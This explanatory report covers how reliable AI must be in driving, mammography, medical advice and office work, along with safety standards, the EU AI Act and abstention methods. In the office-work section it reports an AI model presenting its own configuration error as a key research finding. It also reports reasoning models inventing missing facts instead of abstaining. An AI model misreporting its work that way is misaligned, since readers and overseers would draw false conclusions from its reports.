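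Two types of crash made up a clearly smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. The language model chose the right type in only 74 percent of the cases Jang could check. It tended to label too many crashes as single-vehicle, so correcting its mistakes would strengthen that result. The finding on turning crashes is less certain because the reports contain no separate record of them to check against.

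If a car's total crash rate falls by 68 percent, a type of crash must more than triple its share of all crashes to become more frequent per mile. Jang found no reliable case of this. Crashes while reversing had counted as severe only because the driverless car was towed, which made them at first seem ten times over-represented among severe crashes. Companies often tow a car with only slight damage because it can't resume driving by itself.

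Rear-end crashes show the clearest difference. Human drivers are as likely to hit the vehicle ahead as to be hit from behind. In the more severe crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead only about once for every eight times they were hit from behind. Over Waymo's mileage, human drivers would have had 169 rear-end crashes with injuries, about 85 of each kind, while Waymo's cars had 88. If the same ratio holds for those 88, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead about 10 times and were hit from behind about 78 times. By this rough estimate, they hit the vehicle ahead almost 90 percent less often than human drivers would have, but were hit from behind only slightly less often.

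When a car is hit from behind, the other driver is usually at fault, but braking without good reason makes such a crash more likely. Jang notes that abrupt braking would distort the ratio, but found no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact. The crash descriptions are of limited use for assigning blame because the companies write them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car did the hitting, but the language model's classification based on the text matched those records in only seven. Jang therefore used the contact records.

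Insurance claims offer another check because they depend on who is liable. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises a study by Di Lillo and colleagues that found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries in 25.3 million driverless miles. These rates were 88 and 92 percent below those of human drivers overall, and 86 and 90 percent below those of people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance systems.

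In 52 percent of the driverless crashes in Jang's crash-type study, the car had no passengers, so nobody inside could be hurt. Empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often a crash injures someone. But they can't explain why Waymo's cars injure fewer people outside the car. Waymo reports seven crashes with injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected at the human rate.

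### Breast cancer screening

In medicine, researchers can assign patients to different procedures at random, which makes the groups they compare nearly alike. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) presents the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In one half of the trial, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), as is normal. In the other half, a program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The program also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

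The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening finds nothing and before the next one, or within two years if no further screening is due. The screening missed many of these cancers.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found by screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

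Under the trial's preset criterion, the AI-supported procedure would pass if its rate of interval cancers was no more than 20 percent higher than the other group's. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the procedure passed. But the rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI-supported group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial therefore did not show that the procedure prevents interval cancers, and AusDoc's headline overstates the result.

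The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant but harder to interpret. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported procedure found 29 percent more cancers. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if it misses just as many. The published rates imply about 420 cancers in total in the AI group and about 355 in the other group, though random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Most of the extra 65 must be cancers that would otherwise have come to light later or never. Finding cancers earlier is useful, but women whose cancers would never have come to light had treatment they did not need. It is somewhat reassuring that the increase in sensitivity came from invasive cancers and not from the earliest kind, which are the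 most likely to be harmless.

The AI-supported procedure also cut reading work by 44 percent, so a hospital can get similar or better results with much less work from radiologists. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show how the program would perform alone.

### Medical advice from chatbots

Giving medical advice is more open-ended than finding tumours. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 written consultations in which a family doctor or other generalist had asked a specialist for advice. They listed actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 in all. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated the benefit and harm of each action. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe.

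Wu and colleagues gave the cases to 20 language models and four medical AI tools that look up clinical literature before they answer. Following the advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9 percent of cases for the best system and 24.6 percent for the worst. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 percent, so even the worst system was better than no advice. The medical tools did best. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. All the models did worse when the researchers added details that should not have changed the advice.

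The researchers also recruited 101 generalist physicians, each of whom wrote plans for six cases. They could use only conventional resources for two cases, had the model GPT-5.4 for another two, and could use anything they liked for the last two. They did better with AI than without it, but many AI systems alone did better still.

This comparison used a score that combines *precision* (*P*), the proportion of recommended actions that the experts approved, with *recall* (*R*), the proportion of necessary actions that the plan included:

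*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Both proportions give more weight to actions with severe consequences. A doctor who makes only correct recommendations but writes down only half of what is necessary scores 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. That score is fair if a nurse will follow the plan exactly as written, but too low if the doctor left out steps that any colleague would take for granted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic grader often counted implied actions as omissions, and that both doctors and models may not have considered follow-up and counselling part of the task. Chatbots tend to write long, complete answers, so part of their lead may come from writing more down.

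The physicians were also generalists answering questions that generalists had sent to specialists. The results are therefore strong evidence that current models can help a family doctor with an unfamiliar problem, but not that they make fewer errors than specialists. The study measured only how much harm the advice could have done, because no patient received it.

### Office and research work

People still do much better than AI systems in some office jobs. The research group Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. A top benchmark score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do an employee's work.

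An earlier round, in October 2026, had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. The best two models met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

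In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) regard 65 percent as a failure because an employer would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work, and somebody would have had to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An error like this is more serious than a cluttered chart, because a reader who trusted the report would draw a false conclusion.

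Two features of the test make the models look worse. The models get one attempt, whereas employees can usually ask questions and revise a draft, so a new employee limited to one attempt might not reach 100 percent either. Epoch also removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably. If researchers keep removing tasks that models can do, AI will always look unready on the tasks that remain.

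The Remote Labor Index compares AI with professionals on 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and web apps, that a paid professional has already completed. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that human evaluators rated the work of Fable 5, an earlier model, at least as good as the professional's on 16.1 percent of projects. The best result eight months before was 2.5 percent. An AI system as good as the professionals would score about 50 percent, because two equally good freelancers would each do better than the other about half the time. The evaluators also tried using AI judges, which gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high, so comparisons in which one AI system grades another need checking against human judgement.

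### Is it enough to beat the average person?

There is a strong argument for using a system as soon as it makes fewer harmful errors than people do. Suppose a country has 40,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars that are 10 percent safer than the average driver could do a quarter of all driving. They would save 1,000 lives a year. If the country waits five years for a version that is 80 percent safer, 5,000 people will die whom the earlier cars would have saved. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, saying the important question is "compared with what?" For a patient who can't get an appointment with a specialist, the alternative to imperfect advice may be no advice at all.

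But early use could delay the better version. In the same example, the improved cars would save 8,000 lives a year. If crashes by the first version caused a backlash that kept all driverless cars off the roads for one year after the improved version was ready, more people would die because of the delay than five years of early use had saved. Nobody can calculate this risk precisely, but it is a reason to want more than a 10 percent improvement, even for someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

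The average driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or falling asleep. Suppose dangerous drivers account for a tenth of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 times the careful drivers' rate. A car that is 10 percent safer than average would still crash 1.7 times as often as a careful driver, so most people would be in more danger if they switched to it. The car would have to be 47 percent safer than average to match a careful driver. IIHS's estimate for Waymo is well above this, at 68 percent.

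Other arguments for a higher standard concern how machine errors differ from human ones. People have long experience with tired or distracted drivers, and roads and traffic laws allow for them, but people have much less experience with driverless taxis entering closed freeway lanes. Machine errors can also repeat across a whole fleet, as when one software release led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. A good record is weaker evidence for a machine than for a person, because each software update can change how every car drives. IIHS's data end in 2024, and Waymo has changed its software many times since.

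If Waymo's figures are right, pedestrians are among those who gain most from driverless cars. Some people still object that a company should not expose pedestrians to a new danger merely because the total number of victims falls, since pedestrians do not choose to share the road with these cars and get none of the fares. However, pedestrians did not agree to share the road with drunk drivers either. The objection is stronger when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit, for example if a driverless lorry route made a motorway safer but a village street more dangerous.

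How much these concerns should raise the standard depends partly on how quickly people would notice a system getting worse. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers at their present limited scale, but he considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies do not have to report how many miles their cars drive, so a regulator could not check whether most of them are even as safe as the average driver.

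## How reliable must a high-stakes system be, and can that be shown?

One possible standard is doing better than the average person, but engineers who build chemical plants, railways and aircraft usually set a target for how rarely a system may fail, based on the harm a failure could do. Calculating that target is fairly simple, but showing that a system meets it is much harder, especially if the system contains a learned model.

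### From stakes to a failure rate

Many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It applies to *safety functions*, such as a sensor, a computer and a valve that together release the pressure in a chemical reactor before it bursts. Suppose the pressure rises dangerously once a year, a burst would probably kill someone, and the authorities tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. The safety function may then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed, a probability of 0.0002. If a burst would only destroy equipment and the owner accepted one in 500 years, the limit would be 0.002.

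The standard sorts these limits into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), which Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university text, lists as follows:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

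The middle column covers functions needed less than once a year, and the right-hand column covers those used more often or constantly. The reactor needs SIL 3 if a burst could kill someone and SIL 2 if it could only destroy equipment. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour is one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years of continuous running. Some industries regard SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

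A model that is right 99 percent of the time would reach only SIL 1 if each wrong answer made the safety function fail. The hourly limits are even stricter for a model that makes many decisions. A car's model that judges ten images a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour, so even the weakest hourly limit in the table allows only one dangerous misjudgement in 3.6 billion. The model can correct most misjudgements on the next image, but it repeats systematic ones.

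Regulators also limit how reliable a company may claim its systems are. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, a company can't claim that a plant's ordinary control system fails less than once per 100,000 hours unless its developers treat it as a safety system. For any system, the company can't claim fewer than one dangerous failure per billion hours. The assumed failure rate for a human operator responding to an alarm is one in ten, or one in 100 at best if the designers took exceptional care.

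A SIL also determines how engineers have to work. They can estimate how often a valve will stick from records of other valves, but they can't estimate the number of mistakes left in a new program this way. For higher levels, the standard therefore calls for both lower failure rates and stricter methods, such as automatic checks of error-prone code at SIL 3 and 4.

### Cars and aircraft

As the consultancy Kugler Maag explains, engineers using the car industry's standard, ISO 26262, assess a hazard in a specific situation, such as headlights failing on a dark, winding country road. They rate the *severity* of possible injuries, the *exposure* (how often cars are in that situation) and the *controllability* (whether someone can still prevent the injury). Higher ratings are worse, and the maximum is 3 for severity and controllability and 4 for exposure. The standard's table gives the same result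 as adding the three ratings. A total of 10 requires the strictest level, D, while 9, 8 and 7 require C, B and A. Below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

If a lane-keeping system suddenly steers towards oncoming traffic, an engineer might rate the severity 3 and the exposure 4. When a driver with both hands on the wheel can easily correct the car, the controllability is 1 and the total is 8, which requires level B. Without a driver, the controllability is 3 and the total is 10, so the same fault requires level D. The rating for a car with a driver therefore depends on the assumption that the driver will react in time.

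Aviation sets an even stricter target for the worst failures. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable". The European rules use the same phrase for failures so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type, as the training company Sofema Aviation Services (2024) explains. The usual figure is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

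Regulators arrived at that number by rough division. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, which leaves one in a billion hours for each.

The FAA guidance uses probabilities, but it also says that no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely. This rule protects passengers even when somebody has badly underestimated how often a part fails.

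### Why learned models fit these schemes badly

Lundteigen writes that the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI. ISO and IEC examined the problem in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

TR 5469 divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, which could include a simple formula whose numbers engineers chose by hand. The standards cover only part of the problem for Class II, so developers need additional methods. Nobody knows of adequate methods for Class III. Deep learning models, which include most of the systems described so far, are more likely to fall into Class II or III. A model that keeps learning while in use is acceptable only where it cannot affect a safety function.

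The first difficulty is that a learned model has no written specification. An engineer therefore can't trace each safety requirement to particular lines of code and to the tests for those lines, as they can in conventional software.

The safeguards in an AI system are hard to separate, because fixing one hazard can make another worse. In a conventional system, a fix for one hazard usually doesn't affect the others. But if developers add 10,000 pictures of wheelchair users to a model's training data, the model may get better at recognizing wheelchair users and worse at recognizing cyclists, so the developers have to test everything again.

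Ordinary measures of test coverage don't help much to show that an AI model is reliable. A program that opens a valve above 10 bar has two branches, and a few tests near 10 bar check both. An image model performs much the same multiplications for every picture, so a single test can run all of its code and reveal almost nothing about the next picture. Distribution shift can also make a thoroughly tested model less reliable later.

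TR 5469 instead suggests that developers check that the test data include every identified hazard, cover all reasonable variations of it, and are numerous and diverse enough, and that small changes to an input don't change the result. Ten factors, such as weather and time of day, with five settings each, give almost 10 million combinations. Methods from conventional software testing can cover every pair of settings in a few dozen tests, but these tests may miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as fog, darkness and a wet road.

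Engineers raised similar objections to software. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many doubted that they were suitable for safety functions, because software was less transparent than electrical relays and easy to change, and its faults could go unnoticed for years. As Lundteigen recounts, the industry agreed on methods for using them, and the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. Standards may eventually allow learned models too, and work is under way to turn TR 5469 into a full standard. But many of the methods that made software acceptable depend on people reading the code, and nobody can read a model's billions of adjustable numbers in the same way.

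### The rule of three

If engineers can't establish a model's reliability by inspecting it, they can try to measure it. Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, independently of the others. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*).

This equals 5 percent when *pn* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

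If a program finds all 300 tumours in a test, the 95 percent upper bound on its miss rate is 1 percent. A program that missed 1 percent of tumours would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. Engineers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a safety function is good enough for SIL 3, and about 30,000 for SIL 4. If even one trial fails, they need more trials.

### How many miles are enough?

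The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this calculation to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time.

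Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026 and must have passed 275 million soon afterwards. Kalra and Paddock were therefore too pessimistic about whether a company could drive that far, but right that it could not do so before it began carrying the public.

The distance alone doesn't prove that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and it includes about three crashes of either kind. The distance needed rises to 435 million miles with one death and 711 million with three. The 1.09 figure also covers all types of American roads and vehicles, including motorcycles, which have a far higher death rate, while Waymo drives mostly in cities.

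Less severe crashes provide evidence much sooner because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. This is why Waymo's injury record is much stronger evidence than its record on deaths. Inferring from it that deaths have also fallen requires assuming that the cars don't have an unusual kind of crash that is rare but deadly.

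Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only show that it is below a limit. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would require about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, more than 30 times what Waymo had driven. Safer cars would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer.

### One failure in a billion hours

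Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can establish the reliability of life-critical software by testing alone. By the rule of three, demonstrating a rate of no more than one failure per billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli also considered ways around this. One is to fix each bug that testing reveals and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but extrapolating from thousands of hours to billions provides little evidence of reliability. Another is to run two programs written by different teams. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But separate teams often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that their programs fail independently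 would take as much testing as demonstrating the original target directly.

Simulation can speed up testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator that makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for this. If a driver cuts in dangerously in one of every 100,000 encounters on real roads, but in one of every 100 in the simulator, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The average crash rate stays correct, and researchers need far fewer miles.

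In one simulator, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. Autoware, a free self-driving program popular with researchers, crashed about 1,000 times as often, or once every 332 miles. It passed only six of 14 tests of basic driving skills. The simulation also showed that Autoware stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault.

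This shows that simulation can find faults, but it is weak evidence that simulation can certify a very safe car. Ordinary driving would expose the problems of a program that crashes every 332 miles within days. For a car as safe as Waymo's, the result would depend on whether the simulator includes the rare events that cause its crashes, and nobody can check this for crashes that have not yet happened. The tests also covered only daytime driving in good weather at up to 30 miles an hour.

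### When earlier evidence no longer applies

The rule of three assumes that the system and its conditions stay the same. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but its software changes 24 times, so that each of the 25 versions drives 11 million miles. The latest version's record alone gives an upper bound of 27 deaths per 100 million miles, 25 times the human rate.

Miles driven before a software update should count only in part as evidence about the updated system. Most updates change only some of the software, so the earlier miles are still relevant, but a single update can introduce a dangerous fault, as when a new release led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. The same problem arises when the cars drive in new conditions. If only 1 percent of the miles were in snow, the company has only 2.75 million miles of evidence about snow.

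A company can combine the earlier evidence with the new by starting from how confident it was before the update. Suppose the new version causes either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles. An engineer who is 90 percent confident in the lower figure will be 96 percent confident after 20 million miles without a death. One who starts at 50 percent will reach only 71 percent. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's message to a mailing list for safety engineers, reworks Kalra and Paddock's problem and calls this approach more realistic than theirs, since nobody builds such a car without taking precautions. It adds that confidence after safe driving still depends heavily on confidence before it. The engineers therefore need to justify their initial confidence by other means.

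### What a safety case can add

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a driverless taxi, the main claim might be that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers on city streets in dry weather. Narrower claims support the main one, such as that the car detects pedestrians, that it stops safely if a computer fails, and that the company tests every update before release. Each narrower claim is supported in turn by test results, calculations or driving records. TR 5469 describes using a similar argument to connect checks on an AI system with the level of risk that society accepts.

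When a company writes the argument down, other people can examine the argument's assumptions. A written argument can also combine more kinds of evidence than any single test provides. After an update to the braking software, engineers can look up which claims depended on the old version and test those again. This works less well for a learned model, because retraining can affect every claim about what the model recognises.

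However, a safety case cannot make up for missing evidence. If the claim about pedestrians rests on 3,000 successful tests, the upper bound on the miss rate is still one in 1,000. Small doubts also add up. If the main claim depends on ten independent narrower claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only 60 percent. A hazard that nobody thought of will not appear in the argument.

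The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire, partly because the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A safety case is much more useful if an independent reviewer tries to find its weakest claim.

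### The European Union's AI Act

Because tests before release can't rule out rare failures, lawmakers have to decide what to require in advance and what to deal with after an accident. The EU's AI Act relies heavily on requirements in advance. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, but most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are stand-alone systems, for example in recruitment, education or border control, and others are part of products that already fall under EU safety law. Providers of chatbots have to make clear that users are dealing with a machine, and few or no requirements apply to most other systems.

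Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life. According to *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026), by the German electrical engineering association VDE, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce them, test the system and keep monitoring it after sale. The provider may not sell the system if the remaining risk is unacceptable. EN 18228, a new European standard, ranks the ways to reduce risk: first a safer design, then protective measures, and only then instructions and training for users.

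Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The article also mentions *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers have to state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or in its surroundings. The article says they "may" do this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so a backup plan is one way to comply but isn't required in every case.

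None of the three articles contains a failure rate like those in IEC 61508. No single rate would suit both a program that sorts job applications and one that controls a water supply, but without one, a provider can't tell from the law whether 99 percent accuracy is enough. Technical standards are supposed to give more detail, and a company that follows the official ones will be presumed to comply with the law.

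These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, came into force on July 27, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the dates are now:

| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 |
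| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The bans have applied since February 2025. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the delay gives the standards committee time to finish its work. The delay also means that nobody can use Articles 9, 14 and 15 against the provider of a faulty system for at least another year. Systems on the market before these dates generally remain exempt unless their design changes significantly. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to the EU's existing vehicle and aviation rules.

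### Recalls and lawsuits in the United States

The United States has no comparable general law. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The main remedy for a safety defect is a recall like Waymo's, which manufacturers must report to NHTSA. However, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many medical devices before sale, and California requires permits for driverless cars.

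Lawsuits are meant to make companies careful before an accident happens. While ISO 26262 was still a draft, the National Academies, which advise the US government, noted that carmakers already had much to lose from litigation, warranty claims and damage to their brands. But a company may underestimate the risk of a rare accident, or be unable to pay for a very large one. Lawsuits can also take years. Four years after families first sued Amazon, the courts were still deciding which claims could go to trial.

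Recalls work best for faults that appear often and do little harm at first. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes, which let the company restrict them before any injury was reported. A fault that kills one person every 100 million miles gives no such warning. Owners' complaints can also provide little evidence about new technology. When researchers searched NHTSA's database for problems with lane-keeping systems, they reviewed only 12 complaints, although the agency was screening more than 30,000 a year.

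The EU, too, combines duties before sale with liability afterward. Its new product liability rules cover software as well as physical goods and apply to products sold from December 9, 2026, almost a year before the first of the AI Act's postponed duties takes effect.

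## What design measures catch errors or limit their harm?

Testing can't show that a learned model almost never errs, so engineers usually assume it will and design the rest of the system accordingly. They can let the system decline doubtful cases, compare the results of several systems, or limit the effects of a wrong result.

### When to decline a case

Suppose a system's answer has probability *p* of being right, a wrong answer costs *E*, and deferring the case, usually to a person, costs *D*. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *E*. The system should answer only if this is less than *D*, which means

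*p* > 1 − *D*/*E*.

The computer scientist C. K. Chow published a rule of this kind in 1970. For a film service, a bad suggestion might waste a cent's worth of a viewer's time, while giving the viewer a questionnaire about their tastes instead wastes five cents' worth. The threshold is 1 − 5 = −4. Every probability is above that, so the service should make a suggestion however unsure it is.

Suppose a program proposes drug doses, a pharmacist's check costs $20, and a wrong dose does $100,000 worth of harm on average. The threshold is 1 − 20/100,000, or 99.98 percent. A program that is 99.9 percent sure of a dose should ask the pharmacist, because the expected harm from answering is $100, five times the cost of the check. If one in 10,000 doses is still wrong after the check, deferring costs $30, including the remaining expected harm, and the threshold falls to 99.97 percent. The scoring scheme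 that Kalai and colleagues proposed to stop rewarding guesses uses the same rule, with *D* = 1 and *E* = 1 + *L*.

The program only needs to determine whether the probability is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 80 percent, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88 or 96 percent. But if the program's estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold, it will make a bad decision. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that these are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks.

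The rule therefore depends on calibration. Suppose the program reports 99.99 percent confidence in each of 10,000 doses, but only 99.9 percent of them are right. It answers every time, and the ten wrong doses do $1 million in harm. Sending all 10,000 doses to the pharmacist would have cost $300,000. As with the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested, the confidence scores have to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as being well calibrated on average.

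### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single answer with a list long enough to contain the right answer in a chosen proportion of cases. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are wrong.

Suppose a developer tests a model that diagnoses skin diseases on 99 photographs that have confirmed diagnoses and were not used to train it. For each photograph, the developer calculates a score that is high if the model gave the confirmed diagnosis a low probability. The developer takes the 90th lowest score as a cut-off. For a new patient, the software lists every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

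If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of the patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 90 is therefore 90 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the general result as

*P*(the list contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *α* is the error rate the developer has chosen. This holds even for a poor model, but its lists will be long. With too few confirmed cases, the software has to list every possible answer. A 90 percent guarantee needs at least nine cases, and a guarantee of 99.98 percent, the threshold in the drug example, needs 4,999.

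If a hospital accepts the model's answer when the list contains a single diagnosis and sends all other patients to a doctor, the guarantee doesn't apply to the accepted answers alone, because it covers only the average over all patients. For example, if 95 percent of patients have common diseases and the lists include the right diagnosis for 94 percent of them, the overall figure can be 90 percent even if the lists include it for only 14 percent of patients with rare diseases. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022), a survey, cites a proof that no method can give an exact guarantee for each kind of input without making assumptions about the data.

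The guarantee also fails when the population changes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a label shift, such as a different mix of diseases, is enough to break it. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease, using lists meant to contain the right answer for 90 percent of patients. The lists contained it for 97 percent of patients from the original source but only 22 to 25 percent from another. Two of the models gave a single answer for almost everyone in the new group, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong, so a hospital that acted on every single-answer list would have had no warning of the errors.

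The paper argues that such a collapse is useful because it shows the operator that the model is outside the conditions it was built for. The operator can detect the collapse only by comparing the lists with confirmed diagnoses, which take months to obtain for some diseases. The operator can then restore the guarantee by repeating the procedure with local cases.

Even a change in software settings can break the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models with a target of 90 percent. When the settings matched those used in calibration, the lists contained the right answer 90.2 percent of the time. With different settings, the average fell to 63.9 percent and the worst result was 50.8 percent. The questions hadn't changed, so an operator who monitored only the incoming questions would have missed the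 problem.

### How well language models abstain

In 2025, language models were bad at recognising questions they couldn't answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 such questions. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less often, on average, than comparable models without it. They often invented the missing information, sometimes after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Telling models to watch for unanswerable questions helped somewhat. A small language model judged whether each answer abstained, and it agreed with people in only 88 percent of the cases they checked,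 so small differences between models mean little.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that the internal calculations of reasoning models distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, even when the models answer both. If models already have this information, developers should be able to train them to use it.

Later results suggest that some developers have done so. The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models 6,000 factual questions, without web access, and instructs them to answer only if they are confident. A model's score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would score zero. When *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and the best score was 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the most right answers, at 39 percent,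 but it gave wrong answers to 81 percent of the remaining questions, or about 49 percent of the total.

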